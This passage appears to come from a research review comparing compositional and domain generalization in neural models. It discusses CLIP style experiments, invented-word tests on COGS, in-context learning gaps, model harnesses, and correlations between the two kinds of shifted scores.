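*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports a related result for larger models that learn to write programs. A two-step program is reducible if a shorter program does the same thing, and training on reducible programs can teach a model to look for the shorter one. After training on 100 irreducible two-step examples, models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters solved 17.0%, 18.3% and 25.4% of new two-step problems in at least one of 64 attempts. With only single-step examples, or with two-step examples chosen at random, they solved 0% to 2.2%. Replacing more of the 100 examples with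 reducible ones steadily lowered the score.

### How widely each part must appear

Step-by-step models failed on new compositions in Zhao and colleagues' test but nearly always succeeded in Pruthi and colleagues' test. A likely reason is the number of combinations in training. Even for sequences of two operations, Pruthi and colleagues trained on 24 of the 30 possible orders, so each operation had several different neighbors. A model that learned a rule like "F1 always follows F2" would have made many errors in training.

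Pruthi and colleagues call this property module coverage, and measure how much it changes between training and test. For each position in a sequence, they compare how often each operation occurs there in the two sets. For sequences of length k, the shift is

D_pos = (1/k) Σ_j Σ_t q_j(t) · ln(q_j(t) / p_j(t))

where p_j(t) is operation t's share of position j in training and q_j(t) is its share in the test. If sorting fills the first position in 90% of training sequences and 10% of test sequences, and one other operation fills the rest, the first position contributes 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, before averaging. If an operation never occurs in a position in training but does in the test, the shift is infinite. A similar measure compares pairs of neighboring operations.

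The accuracy of both direct and step-by-step models fell steadily as the positional shift grew. Part of the drop occurred because a strong bias leaves fewer distinct sequences to train on. When Pruthi and colleagues compared models trained on the same number of sequences, the effect of the shift was smaller but still significant. Changing the sequence length also changes which operations occur at which positions, and step-by-step models did well only at lengths close to those in training.

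A model may be unable to use a part where the test requires it, even if that part appears in the training data. COGS has a similar case in language, where some phrases describe only objects in training but describe subjects in the test.

Adding more examples of the same combinations doesn't fix this. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that models generating pictures of colored shapes benefited more from new combinations of color and shape than from more pictures of each combination. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, language models generalized best to unseen compositions when supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used non-overlapping sets of compositions. But breadth may not always be enough. He et al. cite earlier work in which models failed to compose despite good coverage.

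### Llama and programs written by people

Pruthi and colleagues also looked for composition equivalence in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that includes a task in which a model predicts a program's output. Each problem has several solutions written by different people. Two solutions to the same problem are equivalent sequences in the sense above, even if they use different methods.

They chose nine functions with six programs each and fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 100,000 examples. In one version the training data contained none of these programs. In the others it contained four of the six programs for five of the functions, or for all nine. The test then used programs absent from training. (Gemma took part only in the experiment with strings.)

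Accuracy rose substantially when training included other programs for the same function, and only slightly when it didn't. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't change this pattern, so the model wasn't just linking names to outputs. For some functions, such as `distanceTraveled`, the model did reasonably well only if it had trained on an equivalent program. Accuracy on a few others, such as `minLength`, improved without one.

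This is weaker evidence than the string experiment. The programs differed in length, structure and libraries, and Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence is the only explanation. With just nine functions, unusual ones can also affect the average. The result still supports their proposal to call a test composition new only if it computes a function that no training composition computes.

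### Photographs, sketches and a missing cell

None of these experiments measures domain generalization in the usual sense. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) measures both kinds of generalization with the same test pictures. CLIP is a model that learns to match pictures with captions. It classifies a picture by picking the best match from a set of captions, one for each possible class.

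Kempf and colleagues trained their own CLIP models on mixtures of photographs and five other styles of picture, treating each style as a domain. They tested the models on pictures in one style, showing 15 of 345 classes, such as lions, pizzas and tractors. Every training mixture included photographs of all 345 classes, but the mixtures differed in whether they included the test style and, if so, which classes they showed in that style.

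The table shows the percentage of test pictures that CLIP classified correctly, averaged over three training runs:

| Training mixture | Clipart | Infographic | Painting | Quick doodle | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| All styles except the test style | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Photographs, plus the test style without the 15 classes | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
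| All styles, but the test style without the 15 classes | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| All styles, with all classes | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

The first two mixtures test domain generalization (a missing row in the grid of domains and classes), and the next two test compositional generalization (missing cells). Training on more styles clearly helped with clipart and sketches in both cases. Clipart and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and doodles added little or slightly lowered the score.

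Adding images of some classes in the test style to the training data often lowered the score. This is surprising, because a model trained on photographs and on sketches of 330 other classes should have an advantage with a sketch of a lion over one that has never seen a sketch. With photographs as the only other style, the score fell in four of the five columns, and with many other styles, it fell in three. Most of these differences are only one to three points, and scores varied by up to about two points between runs, so a single column isn't strong evidence.

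### Why partial exposure can hurt

Kempf and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut the model learns. Every training sketch shows one of the 330 classes, so the model can learn that anything drawn in pencil belongs to one of them. Given a sketch of a lion, it is biased toward a wrong class that it has seen as a sketch. A model trained without any sketches doesn't have this bias.

They tested this by replacing the training sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy on the 15 classes rose from 19.2% to 27.1% when photographs were the only other style, and from 28.1% to 36.9% with many styles. A model that had seen no sketches reached only 30.1%, well below the 36.9%, so familiarity with the style helps when the shortcut doesn't interfere.

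However, the new sketches may not have removed the shortcut. The model may still link sketches with the classes it saw as sketches, but those classes are no longer among the possible answers, so the link can't cause an error. Someone who uses CLIP with a fixed list of labels would benefit either way, but the higher score doesn't prove that the model learned to separate style from content.

Whether compositional or domain generalization scored higher also depended on the base images. Kempf and colleagues repeated the experiment with CC12M, a collection of about 10 million captioned images, as the base. When training also included the other styles, models that had seen part of the test style now did slightly better than those that had seen none of it, by 2.6 points on clipart and 0.5 on sketches. Without the other styles, partial exposure still lowered the score, by 1.1 points on clipart and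 6.6 on sketches. Kempf and colleagues attribute the reversal to the many sketches and clipart images already in CC12M. If they are right, the models had already seen examples of the "unseen" style, which made both tests less clean than before.

### What the networks share between domains

To see why generalization succeeds or fails, Kempf and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal representation into simpler features. They counted how many of a class's most important features were shared across styles. Training on many styles raised the overlap by about 7 percentage points for clipart and 3 to 4 for sketches.

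Doodles are the clearest failure. The model trained on all styles correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% from classes it had not. Its final representations of doodles were separate from those of other pictures. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the captions caused this, since half of them named the style, so they removed all mentions of style. The final representations of doodles then lined up much better with those of other pictures, but accuracy on classes it had not seen as doodles was still only 0.7%.

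The difference lay in earlier stages of the network. Kempf and colleagues identified the neurons that contributed most to recognizing each class in each style, and the connections between them. Doodles shared fewer of these neurons with other styles, and their networks of connections were less similar (a similarity of 0.218, versus 0.268 for the other styles). The model had apparently learned to recognize doodles through a largely separate mechanism, which works for classes it has seen as doodles but can't use what the model learned from photographs of lions.

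Kempf and colleagues conclude that sharing features and internal mechanisms is crucial for generalization. Their evidence is consistent with this but mostly correlational, and much of it comes from one unusual style. They did not test whether forcing a model to share more of its intermediate processing raises accuracy.

### From letters and pictures to language

The theory fits one text-to-SQL result fairly well. In Gan and colleagues' clause-level training, a program assembled the translated clauses, so the parser didn't have to learn the composition function. This method greatly improved scores on new compositions but made little difference on new databases, where the parser lacked information about the parts. In most language tasks, as Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge, the composition function is unknown and the model has to learn it too.

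Composition equivalence probably matters less for parsers than for models that predict a program's output. A parser writes the query, so its answer shows which operations it used and in what order, much like the output of a step-by-step model. Composition equivalence becomes a problem again when researchers score only the result of running the query.

A language model could plausibly learn a shortcut like the one in CLIP. Suppose a parser trains on many questions that ask for a list of flights but none that ask how many there are, along with questions of both kinds about other databases. It might learn that questions about flights never need `COUNT(*)`, and then do worse at counting flights than a parser that had never seen the airline's database. Researchers could test this by training one parser with the flight-listing questions and another without them, then giving both the same flight-counting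 questions.

CLIP's results on new domains are harder to apply to the parser. A sketch of a lion shares its shape with a photograph of one, but a column named `c1` has nothing in common with the question it answers. CLIP's training data also included photographs of every class in the test, so the correct answer was always a familiar class in an unfamiliar style. The Denver question requires the parser to use table and column names that were in none of its training queries. A closer equivalent for CLIP would be a kind of object that did not appear in its training data in any style, and none of the five mixtures tests that.

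## Does the distinction hold for models trained on much of the web?

A word, combination or domain is new only relative to a model's training data. The small parser was trained on four questions, so anyone can check that `flight` was not among its tables. A large language model is trained on much of the web before fine-tuning, and its developer often doesn't disclose what that text contained. The text surely included material about flights, and it may have included the code for airline databases with a column called `origin`.

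New combinations raise the same problem. COGS uses "hedgehog" as a subject in training and as an object in the test. That combination is new for a network trained only on COGS, but web text probably includes many sentences in which someone finds, feeds or photographs a hedgehog. *COGITAO* acknowledges that tests defined by a specific training distribution can't be run on leading models, because outsiders don't know exactly what those models were trained on.

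In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues studied this problem in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They asked whether scores on compositional benchmarks were rising because models could handle new pairings of objects and properties or because the pairings were already in the training data. On artificial data, where they controlled which pairings occurred in training, accuracy fell steadily as the pairings became less familiar. For three existing benchmarks, they estimated the overlap with the training data, using a public collection of captioned pictures as a stand-in.

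### Replacing known words with invented ones

Psychologists have long used invented words to get around this problem. In 1958, Jean Berko used words such as "wug" to test whether children knew how to form plurals. A child may say "two slugs" from memory, but must apply a rule to say "two wugs".

In 2022, COGS's two designers and a colleague applied the idea to T5-Base. They took the words that COGS restricts to one role in training, such as "hedgehog", and replaced each with an invented string, such as "bahufowu", in both the sentences and the logical forms. They checked that the strings did not occur in T5's pretraining text. T5-Base scored 83% on the generalization test with the original words and 64–69% with the invented ones. Results were similar whether the strings were long or short, pronounceable or random.

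*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) extended the experiment to two splits of GeoQuery (standard and TMCD) and to SCAN's "turn left" test. Pretrained models again lost a lot of accuracy when invented words replaced real ones, but models trained from scratch did not. A model trained from scratch starts with no knowledge of any word, so invented words are no harder for it to learn than real ones. A pretrained model already knows the real words but can't use that knowledge once they are replaced.

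The same knowledge probably explains T5's score on SCAN's original "jump" test, where the training data contains "jump" only by itself. T5 had already learned in pretraining that "jump" is the same sort of word as "run". In Sun and colleagues' experiments, T5 got 95.0% right, while two recurrent networks and a transformer trained from scratch got at most 0.4%. But BART, another pretrained model, also got only 0.4%, so pretraining on many examples of a word isn't always enough.

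Pretraining also has benefits beyond exposure to the test's words. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that models pretrained only on non-English text, or only on program code, did significantly better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch, although both tests are in English. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made the results worse. Code contains English words such as "jump" and "left", so exposure to the test's words might still explain the code result, but it less easily explains the result for other languages.

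### Whether invented words are a fair test

Invented words create other difficulties. T5's tokenizer splits "bahufowu" into pieces that seldom occur together, and the model has to copy all of them into the logical form in the right order. It could make a copying error even in a sentence with no new combination.

The COGS team included a control for this. They tested T5-Base on additional sentences in which each restricted word kept the role it had in training. They also tried a second kind of replacement, adding a new token to T5's vocabulary for each restricted word so that the tokenizer had nothing to split. A new token needs a vector to represent it, and the team tried several ways of choosing its starting value. These are the percentages correct, leaving out COGS's three tests of new structures:

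| Form of the restricted words | Same role as in training | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| Invented strings | 69.9–78.3 | 74.0–79.8 |
| New tokens, random starting vectors | 79.3 | 36.8 |
| New tokens, starting near the average of existing vectors | 37.9 | 7.0 |

With invented strings, T5 did about as well in new roles as in familiar ones. The researchers concluded that earlier studies had overestimated compositional generalization by 14 to 19 points, but the control suggests that most of the loss comes from difficulty with unfamiliar strings in any role.

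The new tokens give stronger evidence of a failure to recombine. With random starting vectors, accuracy was 79% in the familiar role but only 37% in the new one. T5 had learned the training sentences perfectly, and about 97% of its answers included a new token, so it could produce them. Pretraining even seemed to reduce accuracy, as T5-Small got 75% of the full test right without pretraining and 28% with full pretraining.

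However, a pretrained network has adapted to the vectors of real words, and a random vector may be unlike any of them. A network trained from scratch doesn't have this problem because it adjusts to all its vectors together. Starting the new words' vectors near the average of the existing ones was meant to help, but it made the results worse, perhaps because the new words were then too similar to tell apart.

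*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) describes a more careful way to choose the vectors. For Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, it uses invented vectors that are about as far from the center of a group of real words as those words are, but not close to any single word. The models then had to choose between "a" and "an". They almost always chose "a" when the vector was near a reference point for words that start with a consonant, and mostly chose "an" when it was near the one for words that start with a vowel. So pretrained models can apply a familiar rule to a word that exists only as a new vector, although this rule is much simpler than COGS's logical forms.

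Replacing words also doesn't make familiar sentence structures new to a model. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) describes SLOG, an extension of COGS with 17 tests of new structures. Its training set has no relative clauses ("the cake that Emma ate") and no questions with words like "who" or "what". But a pretrained model has already seen many examples of both.

More recent experiments with invented words mostly test whether a model can extend a grammatical pattern. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports a plural test with 30 invented words in each of several languages. A language's number of speakers predicted accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did. Larger communities generally write more text, so a model's success with an unseen word seems to depend on how much text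 in that language it was trained on. But each invented word differed from a real one only in its first consonant, so a model could often succeed by copying the real word's plural.

*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses invented words, to test which new combinations models avoid. Its main finding is that models can interpret unusual combinations but don't learn to avoid the ones that speakers avoid, such as "the asleep cat". Compositional benchmarks like COGS wouldn't reveal this weakness, because every combination in them is acceptable.

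### Examples in the prompt as a training set

Larger models can often learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. Researchers then have no training split in the usual sense, but they can control which combinations the examples contain.

Hosseini, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*, worked out how to do this with existing splits of CFQ, SCAN and GeoQuery. They took the examples from either the training or the test portion and the question from either portion, which gives four settings. When both come from the same portion, the test is in-distribution (ID). Otherwise it is out-of-distribution (OOD). They average the two settings of each type and calculate

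relative gap = (ID − OOD) / ID

If a model gets 60% and 40% right in the two ID settings, and 45% and 30% in the two OOD settings, the averages are 50% and 37.5%, and the relative gap is 25%. Both averages use questions from each portion, so a difference in difficulty between the portions can't create a gap by itself. This is an advantage over many comparisons in fine-tuning studies, where the ID and OOD questions differ.

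Hosseini and colleagues also chose examples that together contained as many of the needed words and query symbols as possible. On GeoQuery, a prompt with one example covered about 75% of these parts in the OOD settings and about 81% in the ID settings. With ten examples, it covered nearly all of them, so the task mainly tested new combinations.

Larger models generally had smaller gaps, but on CFQ and SCAN, only OpenAI's Codex models scored above 1%. On SCAN, the larger Codex model averaged about 16% in the OOD settings and the smaller one about 2%, yet their relative gaps were similar. Gaps are not very informative when scores are this low. All these models are also now several generations old.

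In the same year, Drozdov and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on 500 questions from one of CFQ's MCD splits. The larger Codex model got 80.8% right with plain examples, 87.2% when the examples included intermediate steps, and 94.4% when the prompts had it break down the sentence and solve simpler versions first. CFQ uses more than 50 Freebase types and relations, and a model can't be expected to guess their names. The method therefore picked 4 to 35 examples for each question, from a pool of 1,000, to show as many of the necessary parts as possible. The examples supply most of the new vocabulary, but the model still has to recombine it. *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* reports gains on three datasets from choosing examples in a similar way.

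Drozdov and colleagues considered whether Codex might have seen the test questions in pretraining. They thought this unlikely to explain their results, since prompts with plain examples worked less well. That argument isn't very strong, because a model that partly remembered the data could still benefit from a better prompt, and the plain prompts already scored about 16 points higher than a fine-tuned T5-3B on the same split.

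Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't always help. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on nine datasets that require working out a pattern from examples, including SCAN and COGS. Direct answers were on average 5.1 points more accurate than answers given after written reasoning. Reasoning models, tested separately, used about 40 times as many tokens and did no better than ordinary models that answered directly.

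The result probably differs from Drozdov's because of the examples. Zheng and colleagues gave only inputs and outputs, so the models had to discover the rules themselves, whereas Drozdov's prompts demonstrated how to break a sentence down. On MiniSCAN, a smaller relative of SCAN, models that wrote out their reasoning got 16.65% of answers right. But in a separate check of whether they found the correct rules and applied them correctly, they did both in only 5.32% of cases, so many right answers came with wrong explanations.

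*COGITAO* also used the prompt as a training set when it tested o3 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each prompt had five examples of grid transformations, and the new case required either a combination shown in the examples or one that they left out. Researchers can create a domain shift in the same way, by giving examples about some databases and asking about another, as Arora and colleagues did with Spider and KaggleDBQA. In both cases, the test is known to be new only relative to the prompt, not to the model's training data. GrailQA's "new" domains illustrate the difference, since models that had never trained on its questions did best on that part of the test.

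### A program around the model

In 2026, many systems split a task across repeated model calls, using a program called a harness to decide what text each call receives. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) argue in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that a good harness can break an unfamiliar task into familiar pieces. They call such a task "locally in-distribution" because the model can already handle the input to each call, even if the task as a whole is new.

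Their main example is the Recursive Language Model (RLM), in which a Python program stores the long text and the model sees only the parts it retrieves. Suppose the task is to count the complaints among 10,000 customer messages. A main model writes code that divides the messages into batches, sends each batch to a separate model call for labeling, and adds up the results. The same code works for 80,000 messages, and each labeling call looks the same as before.

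Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. They also tested three changes of subject. In one, they trained on finding documents with similar writing styles and tested on finding similar math problems. The RLM generalized best on all three.

The following scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, come from a related experiment in which they trained on all six short tasks together. The arrows show the change with training. The middle column is a version of the harness that can run code but can't call other models:

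| Test | Model alone | Code only | Full RLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden items, up to 64 times longer | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.56 | 0.02 → 0.88 |
| Following links in a graph, 2–8 times longer | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.14 → 0.84 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
| Labeling and counting questions, 8 times longer | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.14 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.60 |
| Labeling and counting spam, new subject and 4 times longer | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.36 → 0.04 | 0.36 → 0.56 |
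| Finding similar math problems, new task | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.12 → 0.30 |

The middle column helps show where the generalization comes from. For graphs, it comes mostly from ordinary code, since a loop that follows 100 links can also follow 10,000. Code can't judge whether a message is spam, so the labeling tasks need calls to a model. The untrained RLM did poorly on most tests, so the harness isn't enough by itself. The main model also had to learn when and how to divide a task.

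The model learns a procedure, the program repeats it on more material, and the separate calls use what the model already knows about the new subject. This resembles Gan and colleagues' clause-level parser, where a program assembled the translated clauses, except that in the RLM the model writes the assembling code.

The comparison with the model alone isn't entirely fair, because the longest test texts have 2 to 4 million tokens, while the model was built for about 262,000 and needed a technique to extend that limit. Its failure on those texts may have more to do with input length than with composition.

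The learned procedures also transferred only weakly to tasks that required different ones. On eight harder benchmarks, training on the short tasks raised the RLM's average from 15.3 to 22.3, about what the untrained model scored without a harness (22.6). With the stronger Qwen3.8-27B, the average rose only from 46.1 to 48.5. Training on artificial tasks produced a larger gain, to 58.5. Claude Opus 5.5 had studied separate examples from the benchmarks and designed these tasks to be solvable by the same strategies, so the resulting model, RLM-27B, didn't have to discover the strategies itself.

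The clearest test of new combinations used chains of four tasks that RLM-27B could already solve. It solved the tasks 97.5% of the time when given them one by one. If success on each task were independent, it would solve all four about 90% of the time (0.975⁴), and it had two attempts at each. In one continuous session, it completed 55.2% of the chains. After more training, in which it learned to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness, it completed 77.5%. Without that training, a hint to do this lowered the completion rate from 55.2% to 47.2%.

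Zhang and colleagues count a call as "locally in-distribution" if the model can reasonably respond to it, whether or not it resembles anything in the training data. To show that the calls qualify, they report that accuracy on the separate labeling calls was similarly high in training and testing. That is useful evidence that the model could handle these calls, but it doesn't establish that the model had seen anything like them. If "in-distribution" only means that the model can solve a call, the term can't explain why the model solved it.

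### Invented languages and unpublished material

A more direct approach is to test models on material they can't have read. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages in a prompt without giving any example sentences. The languages' rules often conflicted with the usual patterns of written language, so a model that only continued those patterns would tend to get them wrong. The researchers ran five older model versions, including GPT-4o and a Llama model without instruction training, 50 times on each rule.

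For every rule, at least one model's output moved clearly in the direction the rule required, and for most rules, most models' outputs did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. This is evidence against the view that language models only repeat common sequences of words. But moving in the right direction is a much weaker standard than exact match. The languages also combine rare features with ones that occur in no known language, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of new parts from the effect of new combinations.

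An invented language may not be new to a model trained after the language was published. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) gives models nine invented nouns, such as "mawg" and "tomber", and their plural markers. These come from a 2016 experiment with people, so they could have been in the models' training data.

Different kinds of new material also isolate different shifts:

| Material | What is new | What is probably familiar | Closest shift |
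|---|---|---|---|
| Invented word, introduced in fine-tuning | The word's form | The sentence structures | New combination |
| Invented language, described in the prompt | Its vocabulary and rules | The English description and some of the features | Both |
| Unpublished database | The exact schema and contents | Most column names and query structures | New domain |
| Text written after the model's training | Recent names and events | The subject and ways of asking about it | New domain, often a mild one |

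A model could not remember the answers from an unpublished airline database, but the column names might still be familiar ones, such as `number`, `origin` and `weekday`. To test new combinations as well, a designer would have to choose questions with unusual structures, and no one can confirm that a structure is unusual for a model whose training data are secret.

### Whether only the fine-tuning data matter

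One response is to define both shifts relative to the fine-tuning data or the examples in the prompt, and ignore pretraining. The strict definition in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* does this, and researchers can check exactly whether a dataset meets it. Models do fail under shifts defined this way. Llama-3.1-8B was pretrained on a vast amount of text, yet it got most of SCAN's longer commands wrong after fine-tuning on the shorter ones. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned models also failed on new sequences of simple operations. Someone who adapts a model to a narrow task needs to know about such failures, whatever the pretraining data contained.

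But the invented-word experiments show that the fine-tuning data alone don't determine the scores. The versions of COGS with "hedgehog", "bahufowu" and a new token differ only in the replaced words and have the same gaps between training and test, yet T5-Base scored 83%, 64–69% and 6–32% on them, respectively. Any explanation of these scores therefore has to include pretraining, even if researchers leave it out of the definition.

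Pretraining also affects the two shifts differently. In a compositional test like COGS, a model that has read "hedgehog" as an object has seen the kind of example that the designers meant to withhold. In a domain test, the model should use its general knowledge of words, because otherwise it could not connect "leave from" with `origin`. Having seen the particular database or its questions is what spoils the test. So a benchmark like Spider can still be a reasonable domain test for a model that has read a lot about flights, as long as it hasn't read Spider.

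Defining "new" relative to the fine-tuning data works for measuring how well a model adapts, but not for answering the older question of whether a model that has only seen a word in one role can use it in another. To study that in a pretrained model, researchers need access to its pretraining text. They have this access for OLMo, which Zimmerman and colleagues included partly because it is open.

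## Do models that do well on one kind do well on the other?

One way to find out whether the same models do well on new combinations and new domains is to test many models on both and correlate the scores. The correlation will be close to 1 if they do, close to 0 if the scores are unrelated, and close to −1 if the best models on one test are the worst on the other.

A high correlation between the two kinds of scores can be misleading, because better models tend to score higher on everything. In Shaw and colleagues' experiments, T5-3B beat T5-Base on new combinations and on unseen databases, but it also beat T5-Base on a random split. A parser that often wrote invalid SQL would do badly on both tests and raise the correlation further, though its failures would not measure either kind of generalization. It is more useful to check whether models that do better on new combinations than their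 ordinary test scores predict also do better than predicted on new domains.

### How closely shifted scores follow ordinary ones

In many image-recognition tasks, models' accuracy on data like their training data accounts for nearly all the differences in their accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each on both kinds of data. They applied the probit transform, which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%, to both accuracies, then plotted one against the other.

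On most of their datasets, the points fell close to a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for:

| Training images | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small pictures of ten kinds of object | A new collection made the same way | 0.997 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras in other places | 0.881 |
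| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with random noise | 0.44 |

Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

Miller and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to show how such a line can arise. Two classes of points form overlapping clouds. The shift brings the clouds closer together and also moves them in a random direction, independent of the classifiers' training. When the data have many dimensions, the random movement hardly affects any particular classifier, so all linear classifiers lose accuracy by the same rule. If the distance between the clouds shrinks to 70% and their spread stays the same, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 82%, and one with 99% falls to about 95%.

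One exception that matters in practice is a domain shift between hospitals. Models that scored 95% on breast tissue images from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Pretrained models can also fall on a different line from other models, as they did for wildlife photographs but not for satellite images.

When accuracy on two shifted tests rises linearly with ordinary accuracy, the raw correlation between the tests is almost no evidence of whether they require a common skill. Suppose ordinary accuracy accounts for 98% of the variation on each test. The correlation between the tests would be at least 0.96, even if every model that did better on one than its ordinary accuracy predicts did worse on the other.

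For language, the evidence is more mixed. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pretrained models on eight tasks from the GLUE suite and tested them on data from other sources. For example, they tested models trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews on reviews of restaurants and products. For most tasks, scores on the new sources rose roughly in line with ordinary scores. But for MRPC, where a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, models with higher ordinary scores tended to do worse on the new sources. T5-small got 71.6% on MRPC's new sources and ELECTRA-base got 59.5%, although ELECTRA-base had the higher average on GLUE itself (85.9 against 80.4). Yang and colleagues suggest that small test samples may be responsible. The trends for single tasks are also less certain than the image results because they are based on 19 models, most of them variants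 of a few designs.

Some compositional tests show no such line. Sun and colleagues trained six systems on COGS. Five of them scored between 99.1% and 99.7% on ordinary sentences but between 14.8% and 82.9% on the withheld combinations, so ordinary accuracy did not help predict which of the five would generalize. On GeoQuery, however, the same six systems ranked in nearly the same order on the standard split as on the TMCD split. People wrote GeoQuery's questions, and its standard split separates the systems more, with scores from 74.0% to 92.5%.

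### Accounting for ordinary performance

A partial correlation removes the part of two scores that a third score can predict. To compare new combinations with new domains, a researcher would calculate it as follows:

1. Record three scores for each model: on an in-distribution test, on new combinations and on new domains.
2. Fit a line that predicts the new-domain score from the in-distribution score.
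3. Subtract each model's predicted score from its actual score. The difference, called the residual, shows how much better or worse the model did than its ordinary performance would suggest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the new-combination score.
5. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of residuals.

With straight lines, there is a shortcut. Let r_CD be the raw correlation between new combinations and new domains, and let r_CI and r_DI be the correlations of each with the in-distribution score. Then

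partial correlation = (r_CD − r_CI · r_DI) / √((1 − r_CI²)(1 − r_DI²))

The method has two weaknesses. If all the models have nearly the same in-distribution score, as on COGS, there is little to remove. And if that score is a noisy measure of general ability, some of the general ability stays in the residuals and makes the two kinds of generalization look more closely related than they are.

### Ten parsers with both scores

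Gan and colleagues published all three scores for ten text-to-SQL systems on Spider-CG, which recombines clauses from Spider's questions. They did not report correlations, so we calculated the correlations and residuals here from their exact-match scores. The in-distribution score is for questions with neither shift.

The raw correlation between new domains and new composition is 0.56. But both are strongly correlated with the in-distribution score, at 0.79 for new domains and 0.89 for new composition. The partial correlation is

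(0.562 − 0.885 × 0.786) / √((1 − 0.885²)(1 − 0.786²)) ≈ −0.46

So systems that did better than expected on new composition tended to do worse than expected on new domains. The residuals show why. RATSQL with BERT, trained on ordinary SQL, had an in-distribution score of 79.5%. The fitted lines predict 64.7% on new domains and 51.7% on new composition for a system with that score. It actually got 72.0% and 45.1%, so its residuals are +7.3 and −6.6:

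| System | Trained on | New domain, points above or below expected | New composition, points above or below expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATSQL, GAP | Whole questions, SQL | +4.5 | −9.1 |
| RATSQL, BERT | Whole questions, SQL | +7.3 | −6.6 |
| RATSQL, GAP | Whole questions, NatSQL | +1.9 | −4.1 |
| RATSQL, BERT | Whole questions, NatSQL | +1.8 | −4.1 |
| RATSQL, GloVe | Whole questions, NatSQL | −3.7 | −10.3 |
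| GNN, GloVe | Whole questions, NatSQL | +2.3 | +1.7 |
| RATSQL, GAP | Single clauses, NatSQL | +2.7 | +8.4 |
| RATSQL, BERT | Single clauses, NatSQL | −1.1 | +6.4 |
| RATSQL, GloVe | Single clauses, NatSQL | −8.7 | +2.9 |
| GNN, GloVe | Single clauses, NatSQL | −7.0 | +14.8 |

All four systems trained on single clauses did better than expected on new compositions, and three of them did worse than expected on new domains. The negative correlation therefore mostly reflects clause-level training, which helps much more with new compositions than with new databases.

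Among systems trained the same way, those that do better on new domains also tend to do better on new composition. The raw correlation is 0.99 for the four systems trained on whole questions in NatSQL and 0.98 for the four trained on single clauses. These figures again include the effect of general ability. If we compare each of the eight systems only with others trained the same way and control for in-distribution score, the partial correlation is about +0.73. The remaining differences come mainly from the parser's architecture and its word representations (GloVe, BERT or GAP), and better representations help with both shifts.

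These numbers are imprecise. The ten systems are variants of two architectures, so they are far from independent. Even if they were independent, a partial correlation at least as far from zero as −0.46 would occur by chance about one time in five. Leaving out one system, the GNN trained on single clauses, changes the correlation to −0.14. The in-distribution and new-composition questions also come from the same databases, which may be one reason those two scores are so closely related.

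The calculation is still a useful warning that the answer depends on how the models differ. If they differ in their knowledge of words, the two scores will probably rise together, but if some of them had special training for composition, a higher score on one kind may not come with a higher score on the other.

### Whether compositional tests agree with each other

The answer also depends on which tests represent each ability. If two compositional tests rank models differently, they can't both match a domain test's ranking.

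Sun and colleagues measured this agreement with concurrence, the correlation between a set of models' scores on two tests. They mainly used Kendall's τ (tau), which depends only on rank order. If there are no ties, τ is the number of pairs of models that rank in the same order on both tests, minus the number that rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, six models form 15 pairs, so if 12 pairs rank in the same order and 3 in opposite orders, τ is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6.

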